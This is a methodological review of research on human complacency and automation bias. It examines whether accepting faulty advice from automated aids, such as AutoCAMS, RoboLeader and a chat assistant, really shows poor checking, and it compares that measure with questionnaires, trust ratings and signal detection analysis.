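It is tempting to line up the results and conclude that people are more complacent with a chat assistant than with a ship's collision aid, and more complacent with either than with a vehicle planner. The designs differ too much for that:

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | How a person could tell | What counted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
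| Mercado and colleagues | 3 of 8 plans | Messages before the mission | Choosing the recommended plan | 19–45%, depending on explanation |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 1 in 4 | Map and alerts on the screen | Failing to choose the other vehicle | 27–28% without confidence ratings |
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | 4 of 32 turns | Judging the ships' movement by eye | Turning in the recommended direction | 68% |
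| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | 8 of 32 turns | Judging the ships' movement by eye | Turning in the recommended direction | 57% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Random noise of varying strength | Film browser, or record of past rounds | Change in test scores | No such rate |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half | Solving the puzzle | Giving the assistant's answer after opening the chat | 80% |

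The rate at which people accept faulty advice varies as much with the conditions within a task as it does between tasks. Payment and feedback reduced acceptance of the chat assistant's faulty advice from 80% to 58%. The rate was about the same in the second experiment with the ship students, who received a score after every manoeuvre. Explanations alone changed the rate among Mercado and colleagues' participants by 26 percentage points.

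The tasks also differ in how often people make mistakes without advice. In the 2024 vehicle study, people chose wrongly 16% of the time when practicing by hand and about 28% of the time when given wrong advice. In the first chat experiment, people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, compared with 69% when the assistant had the wrong answer. The increases, about 12 and 14 points, are nearly the same, although the acceptance rates were 28% and 80%. The increases are not strictly comparable, because practice came before the main task in one study and many people never opened the chat in the other, but they show that much of a high acceptance rate can come from the difficulty of the problem.

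## Does accepting a wrong recommendation show that the person did not check?

Accepting a wrong recommendation is a sign of complacency only if people who check it will find the error and people who find the error will reject the recommendation. If both assumptions hold, anyone who accepts the recommendation cannot have checked it. Researchers can test this by recording what people looked at before they decided. Dietrich Manzey and others at the Berlin Institute of Technology have done so in several experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulation in which people manage a space capsule's air supply.

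### A log of every reading

AutoCAMS automatically keeps the capsule's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A red light then comes on, and the participant has to find the cause and choose the right repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the participant controls the faulty subsystem by hand. If the repair was the wrong one, the light stays red. The participant also has to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. These extra tasks compete with the automated task for attention, and such competition is a condition for complacency according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

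An aid called AFIRA diagnoses the cause of each fault as soon as the light comes on. The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that would confirm or refute the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. Each click shows one reading for ten seconds, and the computer logs the click.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, credit the method of scoring these clicks to a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, A. D. Hüper and Manzey. The researchers list the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, then calculate what share of them the person opened between the alarm and the repair order. Someone who opened three of four readings would score 75%. In the 2012 experiments, the simplest faults required two readings and others three or four. The hardest required two readings and two test adjustments to the system, because two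 different faults would otherwise look the same.

The list specifies how much checking would have been enough, which the three-part definition of complacency leaves open. It doesn't establish whether a sensible person would check that much every time. The score also ignores anything the participant looked at before the alarm. Clicking to see a reading takes more effort than glancing at a gauge, so people may check less here than they would at an open instrument panel. A click also doesn't prove that the participant read what appeared on the screen.

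### Did the people who made the error check less?

In the 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used the aid, and 21% followed it when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Those who followed it had generally been accepting its diagnoses without checking them enough. Few of the people who opened every necessary reading made the error. Accepting a wrong diagnosis was therefore a fairly good sign of poor checking in this experiment.

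Exposing people to a few failures during training made them check more, although still not completely. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 study with the same aid, in which people who had seen false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that failures might occur. But they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

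In Bahner and colleagues' own experiment, where some people experienced missed alarms during training, the aid also gave a wrong diagnosis for the last of 14 faults. Of the 23 people in the analysis, 74% followed it. About 80% of those who followed it had skipped some of the necessary checks, while 20% had opened all the information they needed to prove the aid wrong.

The two groups differed even more clearly in their earlier behavior. During the first nine faults, when every diagnosis was correct, the people who later accepted the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later caught it opened 89%. Only about six people caught it, so the 89% is rough, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

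The first experiment in the 2012 paper gave a different result. Fifty-six engineering students trained for half a day and returned for five blocks of 40 minutes. Fourteen always worked by hand. The other 42 used one of three versions of AFIRA. One gave only the diagnosis, another added a list of what to do, and the third carried out the whole repair once the participant confirmed. The experimenters warned all 42 to check. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 followed it. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not too hard.

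Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had checked too little. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed. Students who made the error did not differ significantly from those who avoided it in the share of necessary readings they had opened. Knowing only that a student accepted the wrong diagnosis would have been almost no help in guessing how many of the readings that student had opened.

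| Experiment | People who received the wrong diagnosis | Followed it | Of these, checked too little | Of these, opened everything necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | about 80% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 56 students | 42 | 18 (43%) | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, 88 students | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 6 | 5 |

The results probably differed because people in the 2012 experiments checked much more. In the 56-student experiment, they opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working properly. Participants in the 2008 missed-alarm experiment opened about 60% of the relevant readings. The percentages are not quite comparable, because the 2012 scoring separated necessary readings from merely useful ones. Students opened fewer of the useful readings as the session went on, which Manzey and colleagues regard as learning to check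 efficiently.

An accepted error is most reliable as a sign of poor checking in groups where many people skip their checks, because skipped checks will then explain most of the errors. If nearly everyone checks, the remaining errors must mostly have other causes. This is a problem for a measure meant to find out whether poor checking is common, because the measure's reliability depends on the answer.

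Students also skipped more steps when the check took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students whose aid carried out the repair completed fewer steps than the others. Most of them opened the readings but skipped the test adjustments. Eye tracking alone would not have detected this, because they looked in all the right places.

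### Looking without taking it in

Some students opened the reading that proved the aid wrong and still agreed with the aid. Manzey and colleagues found a clue to why in how long the students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, the students who would later miss its error spent as long as those who would catch it. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

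The researchers concluded that these students had kept checking, as their training required, but had stopped paying attention to what they were looking at. The 2012 paper also cites similar evidence from a 2007 simulator study, in which Nadine Sarter and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that pilots could look at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still get the mode wrong.

The time per reading doesn't prove it, though. A person who notices a contradiction will stop and study it, so the longer times may be a result of noticing the error, in which case they are little evidence of what made noticing possible. The short times show that these students did not react to the contradiction, but they could have either failed to take in the number or taken it in and dismissed it at once.

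To separate these possibilities, Manzey and colleagues ran their second experiment, with 88 students and only the version of AFIRA that carried out the repair. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had already reported it at a conference, so the two accounts are of the same people. (The conference paper calls students who had met an early failure "less complacent", and the journal article, with identical figures, calls them "less biased".)

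The simulation stopped as soon as each student had accepted or refused the final, wrong diagnosis. The student then had to state what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to each other. Together with the click log, the answers sorted the errors into three routes:

| Route to the error | What the log and the answers showed | Students |
|---|---|---|
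| Not checking enough | The student had not opened every necessary reading | 6 |
| Looking without taking it in | The student had opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Discounting the evidence | The student had opened them all and reported the contradiction, but followed the aid | 1 |

Three of the four students who had looked at the readings without taking them in made the same mistake. They said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been correct, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings related, although the log showed that he had looked at both. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error had trouble recalling what they had checked.

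Some of that contrast would appear even if everyone had paid equal attention at first, because students who spotted a contradiction had a reason to dwell on the numbers and so to remember them. The three wrong answers about the nitrogen flow might have come from students who paid no attention and filled the gap in memory with whatever fitted the diagnosis, or from students who looked at the reading but misread a low flow as normal because they expected it to be. Manzey and colleagues thought this kind of expectation unlikely in their first experiment because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid. The wrong answers in the second experiment make it harder to rule out.

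In either case, the students failed to use evidence they had opened. Whether that counts as complacency depends on what "checking" means. If it means only opening the evidence, which is what the click log records, they checked perfectly. If it also includes comparing the reading with the diagnosis, they did not check at all, and accepting a wrong diagnosis would be a fair sign of that. Under this broader definition, ten of the 11 errors came from poor monitoring, compared with six under the narrower one.

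### Seeing the contradiction and following the aid

The one student who reported the contradictory readings correctly could give no clear reason for following the aid. Discounting looks rare at one case in 11, but the students had little reason to discount the readings in AutoCAMS, because they had learned to diagnose these faults without help and the readings on the screen were current.

Discounting may be more common where the evidence is less plain. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots often followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and they did worse than pilots who had no aid. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do than when it only reported where the ice was. Pilots can feel how the aircraft is behaving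 without looking anything up, whereas students in AutoCAMS have to open a reading. A failure to check is therefore less likely to explain the pilots' errors, though they may have been too busy to notice what they felt.

Discounting could even be reasonable in the convoy task. Unlike a student looking at a flow meter, a participant had to decide which of two reports from elsewhere to believe, and either one might have been the newer.

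### People who don't check and are never caught

A lack of accepted errors also doesn't show that a person checked. As long as the aid is right, someone who accepts every diagnosis without checking it has the same count of accepted errors as someone who verifies everything, which is zero. In the 2008 missed-alarm experiment, people left about 40% of the relevant readings unopened during the nine correct diagnoses. A count of accepted errors could not reflect those skipped readings, because there were no errors to accept.

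Even a wrong diagnosis reveals only some of the people who neglect checks. In the larger 2012 experiment, nine of the 44 students who had not met an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis. Yet Manzey and colleagues report that almost all 44 had neglected some of their checks during the session. Most of them avoided following the wrong diagnosis because they happened to check at the right time or open the right readings.

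Whether a person accepts a wrong recommendation can depend partly on luck. If a person checks a random half of all recommendations, and always catches an error when checking, they have a 50% chance of catching a single wrong recommendation, which is all that most people in the AutoCAMS experiments had. With six, as in the convoy experiments, their chance of catching all of them is below 2%. But a much more careful person, who checks nine recommendations out of ten, still has a 47% chance of accepting at least one of the six. With only a few wrong recommendations, researchers can learn something about a group, but very little about whether a particular person who accepted one is complacent.

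Adding more wrong recommendations would make individual scores steadier, but it would also change the behavior researchers want to measure. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. In the longer version of the session, students who had seen the early error opened 97.4% of the necessary readings from then on, and the others opened 92.0%. Whether students received five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one made no significant difference.

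Noticing one failure was enough to make people check more for up to two hours, so an experiment with six failures may end up measuring people who have already become more careful. Warnings had less effect. Every student had been told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it, but a fifth of those who had only the warning still followed the wrong diagnosis. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS results are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", but they also show that experiencing a failure can reduce the bias considerably.

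### What the convoy's eye tracker recorded

In the convoy experiments, an eye tracker recorded each participant's gaze position on the screen 120 times a second, synchronized with the performance data. Over three half-hour missions, that comes to roughly 650,000 gaze positions per person.

In their Army report, Wright and colleagues used the recordings to measure mental workload. They calculated how often a person's gaze settled on one point, how long it stayed there and how wide the pupils were, then averaged each figure over all three missions. These measures are uncertain signs even of workload. The researchers note that a long fixation can mean deep thought, but that studies of people on watch suggest it can also mean boredom or daydreaming.

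The averaging is a greater problem for measuring complacency. Of the roughly 60 messages in a mission, only two gave the participant reason to overrule RoboLeader. Reading those two would take a few seconds of gaze on one small window, so a participant who skipped them but read everything else would have nearly the same averages as one who read every message.

A participant who accepted the detour around fog that was no longer there may never have looked at command's message, or may have read it properly and then forgotten it. Both cases get the same score, but the participant who forgot had monitored the situation as the task required, and a poor memory is not evidence of complacency.

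Forgetting probably explains little of the acceptance of wrong recommendations in AutoCAMS, because students could reopen any reading while deciding. It may have contributed in the convoy task, where people with poorer working memory accepted more faulty advice in the second experiment. Decision times can't show whether a person forgot the message or never read it, because either way the person has equally little information to consider.

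The eye-tracking recordings could probably answer part of the question. Command's messages appeared in their own window, directly below RoboLeader's, and the recordings are synchronized with mission events. For each faulty recommendation, an analyst could work out whether the participant looked at command's window after the deciding message arrived, and for how long. If participants had not looked at the deciding message before most incorrect acceptances, the case for complacency would be much stronger. This criticism applies only to the averaged measures in the Army report, not to the project's separate paper on eye movements and complacent behavior.

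Command also asked participants about the reasons for the convoy's current route, which tested whether they understood the events that should have guided their choice. Wright and colleagues compared the groups' average scores on these questions. Matching each person's answers to their route choice might show whether someone who accepted the detour still believed there was fog ahead.

### What a study needs to log

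To show that a person who accepted a wrong recommendation checked poorly, researchers first need to list the facts that would expose each faulty recommendation, as the AutoCAMS researchers did. They also need to record whether the person looked at those facts before deciding. They should record checking for correct recommendations too, because that is where most unchecked acceptances go unnoticed.

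Some recent experiments with AI advice record at least some of what people looked at. The 2026 fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues let people open the documents behind an AI's verdict, much as AutoCAMS let them open a reading. The 2025 study of people searching for undersea threats recorded which wrong calls each person had seen. Neither record shows what people took in, because someone can open a document and only skim it, just as a student can open a flow meter and miss that the flow is low.

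Researchers have to ask participants to find that out, and the timing is difficult. Asking before the decision reminds people to check, while asking afterwards teaches them what to expect the next time. Manzey and colleagues avoided both problems by asking once, right after the final decision, and ending the session there. This design yields at most one usable error per person, so their account of the three routes rests on 11 of 88 students.

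Even a perfect log of clicks and gaze would not show whether a person had checked some kinds of advice. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, people could check the chat assistant's answer only by doing the sum in their heads. Opening the chat showed that they had asked for advice, but a person who then worked through the bat-and-ball problem and got it wrong would leave the same record as one who copied the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people to write down their working, which would probably make them check more than usual.

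## Does the count agree with questionnaires and trust ratings?

Several questionnaires try to measure complacency potential, a person's general readiness to leave automation unchecked. Using them is much easier than logging every reading a person opens. If they succeed, and if accepting faulty recommendations is a sign of complacency, people with high scores should accept more of them.

### The two questionnaires

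Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale in 1993. They began with 100 statements about automation, which four readers cut to 16. People rate their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. One statement is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller", and another is that automatic landing systems have made air travel safer. Merritt and colleagues point out that the questionnaire mostly concerns trust in particular machines, some of them now obsolete. A person could agree with the statements about ATMs and landing systems and still watch automation closely.

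In 2019, Merritt's group published a replacement, the revised Automation-Induced Complacency Potential scale. It has ten statements, none of which names a particular technology. Five concern handing over work, such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload", and five concern neglecting monitoring, such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". Two of the monitoring statements are scored in reverse because agreeing with them means checking more. Many of the ten describe a busy person, because the researchers suspected that almost everyone would otherwise say they monitored automation often.

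They tested the statements on 475 people recruited online, using half the sample to group statements that people tended to answer alike and the other half to check the grouping. The statements fell into the two sets described above. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so a person's keenness to use automation is a poor guide to whether they think it needs watching. Most people liked the idea of handing over work (an average of 4.03 out of 5) but were divided about monitoring (3.00).

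The older questionnaire had a correlation of 0.54 with the part on handing over work and 0.05 with the part on monitoring. It seems to measure enthusiasm for automation much more than reluctance to check it. (Merritt and colleagues could obtain only 12 of its 16 statements.)

To test what the new scale predicted, the researchers asked people to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. People rated how often they would monitor the automation, from "never" to "constantly". Those who scored higher on the scale's part about neglecting monitoring said they would monitor less, with a correlation of −0.38. The older questionnaire and the new scale's part about handing over work were barely correlated with the ratings (−0.08 and −0.07). The paper's abstract gives the first correlation as −0.42, but that figure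 is a regression weight.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because one set of opinions predicted another very similar set. People who had just agreed that monitoring was a waste of time then said they wouldn't do much of it. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical behavior may differ from real behavior and recommend testing the scale with eye tracking.

### High and low scorers in the convoy

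Wright and colleagues gave convoy participants an updated version of the older questionnaire before training, so experience with RoboLeader could not have affected their answers. Totals could range from 16 to 80. The researchers split each experiment's participants into high and low scorers at the middle score. They predicted that high scorers would refuse fewer faulty recommendations and trust RoboLeader more.

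In the first experiment, high and low scorers on the questionnaire did not differ significantly in how many faulty recommendations they refused or in their trust ratings. In the second, low scorers refused significantly more of the faulty recommendations. Wright and colleagues found this difference only among people who received explanations. However, the test of whether the difference varied between the message groups was not significant, and only five of the 20 people in the reason group were low scorers. Trust ratings again showed no relationship with questionnaire scores.

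High scorers in the second experiment also refused more of the *correct* recommendations, which is unexpected of people inclined to leave automation alone. Each extra point on the questionnaire was associated with about 0.28 more wrong decisions out of 18, of which 0.23 were incorrect rejections and only about 0.05 were incorrect acceptances. The figure for acceptances corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.16, too small to be significant among 60 people. The comparison of high and low scorers gave a stronger result, perhaps because it took the message groups into account.

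High scorers may have paid less attention to everything. They also did worse on questions about what the convoy had passed, and a person who misses messages from command can reject correct recommendations as well as accept faulty ones.

There is also some doubt about whether a high score means high complacency potential. The Army report states that it does, but also that "strongly agree" earned one point and "strongly disagree" five, except on some reversed statements. If most of the statements favour automation, as the 1993 examples do, this scoring would give enthusiasts the lowest totals. The convoy participants averaged about 2.5 points per statement in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second. The online sample, whose enthusiasts scored high, averaged 3.6. Reversing the convoy scores would give 3.5 and 3.7, close enough to the online average to suggest that high convoy scores may mean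 low complacency potential.

If the scores did run backwards, the sceptics refused more good advice, as expected, but they also accepted more bad advice, which is hard to explain. Half of the result is puzzling whichever way the scores run, so the second experiment is poor support for the questionnaire.

### What people said about the traffic maps

The everyday route-planning study, *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, used a German translation of the newer scale that replaced "automation" with "AI". Neither part of the scale correlated significantly with how often people followed faulty advice.

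People who received explanations followed more faulty advice but had a lower average score on the whole questionnaire (3.17, compared with 3.46). The difference in scores was clear only in the part about handing over work. A researcher who had used the questionnaire alone would have concluded that explanations reduced complacency.

After the maps, the researchers also asked participants whether they had trusted the AI blindly, and 87.8% said no. That answer could be truthful even though participants had followed nearly half of the faulty recommendations. Someone who accepted two faulty recommendations and refused the other two, for example, had not followed the AI blindly. People can check some advice and still miss some errors without realizing it, especially when nobody tells them whether their choices were right.

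Harbarth and colleagues suggest that people followed the route advice out of habit and began to reflect only when they were asked directly about monitoring. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much people reflected.

### Trust ratings and compliance

Trust ratings have correlated more strongly with behavior than complacency questionnaires have, although usually with a different kind of behavior. In the ship experiments, Pharmer and colleagues asked students afterwards to rate their trust in the collision-avoidance aid on a ten-point scale. In the first experiment, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in compliance. In the second, the correlation was 0.59 among students who saw the aid's confidence and 0.67 among those who did not.

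These figures cover right and wrong advice together. Most recommendations in the first experiment were right, so a student with a high compliance rate was mostly following good advice. Students who complied more also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.62. The 0.45 therefore does not show that trusting students accepted more *wrong* recommendations, which is what matters for complacency.

Even these correlations are unusually high. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence.

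Factors other than trust can determine whether a person relies on a system. Pharmer and colleagues give the example of workload, which may make people comply more with an aid without increasing their trust in it. Trust and acceptance can still go together, as in the first convoy experiment, where the group that accepted the least faulty advice also gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings.

### How much agreement is possible with so few errors?

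The less consistent a measure's scores are, the less closely it can agree with another measure. If people took a test again with similar but different questions, some of their scores would change by luck. Test designers call the consistency of scores "reliability," but that word could be confused with how often an automated system is right. Consistency ranges from 0, when differences between people's scores are all due to luck, to 1, when none are.

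The consistency of the convoy counts can be estimated from their averages and spread. In the second experiment, people accepted an average of 1.13 of the six faulty recommendations. If everyone had been equally likely to accept each one, luck alone would have produced a variance (a measure of spread) of about 0.92. The actual variance was about 1.64, so luck could account for more than half of it. A standard formula, Kuder–Richardson 21, converts this into a consistency:

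6/5 × (1 − 0.92/1.64) ≈ 0.53

The formula assumes that all six recommendations were equally hard to refuse, and gives too low a figure if they were not.

The highest correlation that two imperfect measures can show is the square root of their consistencies multiplied together. The monitoring part of the newer questionnaire had a consistency of about 0.83 in the traffic-map study. The table shows what would happen if researchers compared it with counts based on different numbers of faulty recommendations, all about as steady as those in the second convoy experiment:

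| Faulty recommendations per person | Consistency of the count | Highest possible correlation | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The traffic-map study had four faulty recommendations. If its count was this inconsistent, a perfect correlation between complacency potential and behavior would have appeared as only 0.60, and a true correlation of 0.40 as about 0.24. With 90 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be significant, so the study would have missed a true correlation of 0.40 more than a third of the time. Its null result rules out a very strong relationship but is weak evidence against a moderate one.

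Participants in the first convoy experiment varied much more, with some accepting every faulty recommendation and others none. The same calculation gives a consistency of about 0.84 for their counts, which is as good as that of many questionnaires. Yet the questionnaire was not significantly related to the count in that experiment, while it was in the second, where the count was less consistent. Having only six faulty recommendations cannot explain this pattern.

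### Other reasons for weak agreement

A narrow range of scores could also hide a relationship. Scores ran from 28 to 49 in the first convoy experiment and from 25 to 47 in the second, on a scale that goes up to 80, so most "high" scorers were below the middle of the scale. But the students' scores were about three-quarters as spread out as those of the online sample, which would reduce a correlation of 0.40 only to about 0.31.

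The timing of the questions matters more for the other studies. Pharmer's students rated their trust after seeing how well the aid performed, so those who had noticed its errors had a reason both to refuse its advice and to give it a low rating. This could have made trust and compliance seem more closely related than they were before the students used the aid. The participants with the traffic maps also answered the questionnaire last, and their scores differed depending on whether they had received explanations, which should not affect a measure of a person's general tendencies.

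Explanations lowered questionnaire scores and raised acceptance of faulty advice, so combining people who received explanations with people who didn't would lower the overall correlation. This could have hidden a small positive relationship within each group. Calculating the correlation separately for each group would show whether it did.

The questions may also have been too general for the task. A person who ignores a thermostat for months may still study a route before taking it. The newer scale asks what people do when they are busy, but the participants with the traffic maps had no other task. Someone who neglects monitoring only when busy would have had no reason to neglect it there, so the study was not a fair test of what the scale is meant to predict.

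Even with perfect questions and hundreds of faulty recommendations, the measures might not agree closely, because accepting an error depends on more than willingness to check. Memory, for example, played some part in the second convoy experiment. In one of the AutoCAMS experiments, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. An accurate questionnaire about neglecting monitoring should give those 11 students low scores even though they accepted the error, which would weaken its correlation with accepted errors.

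This last explanation has the best support, since it is based on a direct record of what people checked and fits the first convoy experiment, where the count was consistent but unrelated to the questionnaire. The count can be consistent because people apply the same rule each time, such as accepting any detour at least as safe as the original road, and neither questionnaire covers such rules.

A better test would compare scores on the monitoring part of the newer scale with how much people actually check. In AutoCAMS, researchers could give people the questionnaire a week beforehand and then calculate the share of necessary readings each person opened. With 18 correct diagnoses and at least two necessary readings for each, they would have at least 36 observations per person before the aid made its first mistake.

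## Can the count separate complacency from poor ability, a habit of agreeing and sensible reliance?

Two convoy participants might read none of the messages, with one accepting every route change and the other refusing every one. By the count alone, the one who refused would look like the better monitor, although neither monitored anything.

Habit is only one of the factors other than complacency that can raise or lower the count. A person may accept a faulty recommendation after trying hard to judge it and failing, or because they have sensibly decided that avoiding the occasional error isn't worth the effort of checking.

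### Telling judgement from habit

Signal detection theory is a method that psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, where an observer can score many hits simply by reporting a blip every time. It needs two rates. Here H is the share of right recommendations that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Two formulas then give sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c):

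d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity is zero when a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it rises as the two rates move apart. Response bias is negative for people who lean towards accepting and positive for people who lean towards refusing. Someone who accepts 95% of all advice, good or bad, has a d′ of 0 and a c of about −1.6. Someone who accepts 5% of all advice has the same d′ and a c of about +1.6. (The two imaginary participants are more extreme still, but z is infinite for rates of exactly 0% or 100%.)

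Wright and colleagues calculated d′ for how well convoy participants spotted threats on the cameras, but scored the route decisions with simple counts. The averages in their report allow a rough rescoring. For the no-explanation group in the first experiment, H is 93% and F is 54%. That gives a d′ of 1.47 − 0.10, or about 1.4, and a c of about −0.8. The same calculation for all six groups gives:

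| Group | Experiment 1: d′ | Experiment 1: c | Experiment 2: d′ | Experiment 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.4 | −0.8 | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| Reason | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Reason and age | 1.7 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In the first experiment, the group given a reason judged the recommendations better and was also less ready to agree with them. Its lower readiness to agree could not have produced the result alone. If the group had kept its weaker bias but had the no-explanation group's sensitivity, it would have accepted about 32% of the faulty recommendations and 82% of the correct ones, but it accepted 19% and 91%. The no-explanation group is described as performing no better than chance, but guessing gives a d′ of 0 and the group's d′ in the table is higher.

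Incorrect acceptances in the no-explanation group fell sharply between the two experiments, which Wright and colleagues took as strong evidence of less complacency. But sensitivity hardly changed, from 1.4 to 1.5, while response bias shifted from a clear leaning towards accepting to a slight leaning towards refusing. On these figures, people in the second experiment were no better at recognising a bad route change and were less willing to accept any route change.

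This analysis uses group averages, which can make people look less able than they are. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 2. One leans towards accepting advice, and accepts 98% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong. The other leans equally far towards refusing, and accepts 50% of the right advice and 2% of the wrong. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which correspond to a d′ of only 1.3. The no-explanation group in the first experiment was split in a similar way, with six people accepting every faulty recommendation and two accepting none. Scores in the reason group varied far less. Averaging may therefore account for part of the gap between 1.4 and 2.2, and reasons may have changed habits more, and improved judgement less, than the table suggests.

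Scoring each person separately would avoid this problem, but six faulty recommendations are too few to do it well. Analysts usually avoid infinite values of d′ by adding half an acceptance to each count and one recommendation to each total. With that correction, a participant who got all 18 decisions right would have a d′ of 3.2, and one incorrect acceptance would lower it to 2.6.

The same arithmetic changes the picture of several later experiments:

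| Experiment and condition | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues: plans only | 45% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Mercado and colleagues: plans, reasons and uncertainty | 19% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Traffic maps: no explanation | about 34% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Traffic maps: explanation | about 59% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2024 vehicle study: shorter explanation | 28% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 2024 vehicle study: longer explanation | 27% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
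| Ships, first experiment | 68% | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The ship students accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as the students in the 2024 vehicle study, mainly because they could barely tell wrong advice from right. They were only slightly more inclined to agree.

### How much agreeing is sensible?

"Response bias" sounds like a fault, but if most of the advice is right, a person who is unsure should lean towards accepting it. When both kinds of mistake cost the same and reliability is R, the bias that produces the most right decisions is:

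best c = ln[(1 − R) / R] / d′

RoboLeader was right two-thirds of the time, which makes the top of this fraction −0.69. For someone with a d′ of 1.4, the best c is about −0.5. The no-explanation group in the first experiment had a c of −0.8, a stronger bias towards agreeing, but this barely lowered its accuracy. With the ideal bias, people of the same sensitivity would have got 14.0 out of 18 decisions right, compared with the 13.9 implied by the group's average errors.

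Ideal decision-makers with equally blurred information would still have accepted about 43% of the faulty recommendations, or 2.6 out of six. The group that looked most complacent accepted 3.25 on average, so an ideal decision-maker would have made most of the same incorrect acceptances. In the second experiment, the no-explanation group should again have leaned towards accepting, by about −0.5, but it leaned slightly towards rejecting. This made the group look much less complacent, although each person made about one fewer correct decision as a result.

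The participants could not have worked this out, since they knew only that RoboLeader was imperfect. The assumption that both kinds of mistake were equally serious is also doubtful. The experimenters had said that every alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so taking a needless detour was probably the less serious mistake, and it would have been reasonable to lean even more towards accepting.

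The no-explanation group may still have been complacent, because its information may have been poor through neglect. A participant who ignores command's messages will have a d′ near zero, and so will one who studies every message but cannot work out which stretch of road it refers to. Signal detection removes the habit of agreeing from the score but does not distinguish neglect from poor ability.

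### What could people have done without the advice?

One way to measure ability is to give the same problems to people who receive no advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which pilots in a simulator had to deal with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine, so three-quarters of the pilots could handle the problem without automation.

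The loss as a share of the original successes is a fairer measure of the harm than the raw 75%:

share misled = (success without advice − success with wrong advice) / success without advice

For the pilots, this is (75 − 25)/75, or 67%. In the AutoCAMS experiment with 56 students, 93% of those without an aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly, compared with 57% of those whose aid was wrong, so the share misled was about 38%. In the first chat-assistant experiment it was about 31%, including people who never opened the chat. The formula is accurate only if wrong advice never prompts anyone to check and find the right answer. If it sometimes does, the true share misled is higher.

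The convoy experiments had no unaided group. Participants had all the information they needed, but they may not have been able to use it while watching several cameras. A group that chose routes without RoboLeader would have shown how often people take a detour around fog that has already cleared.

Testing an unaided group shows how well people do on average without advice, but not which individuals gave up a right answer after seeing it. To find that out, researchers ask each person for an answer, show the advice, then ask again, which has become the usual design in research on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them recorded an answer before showing the advice.

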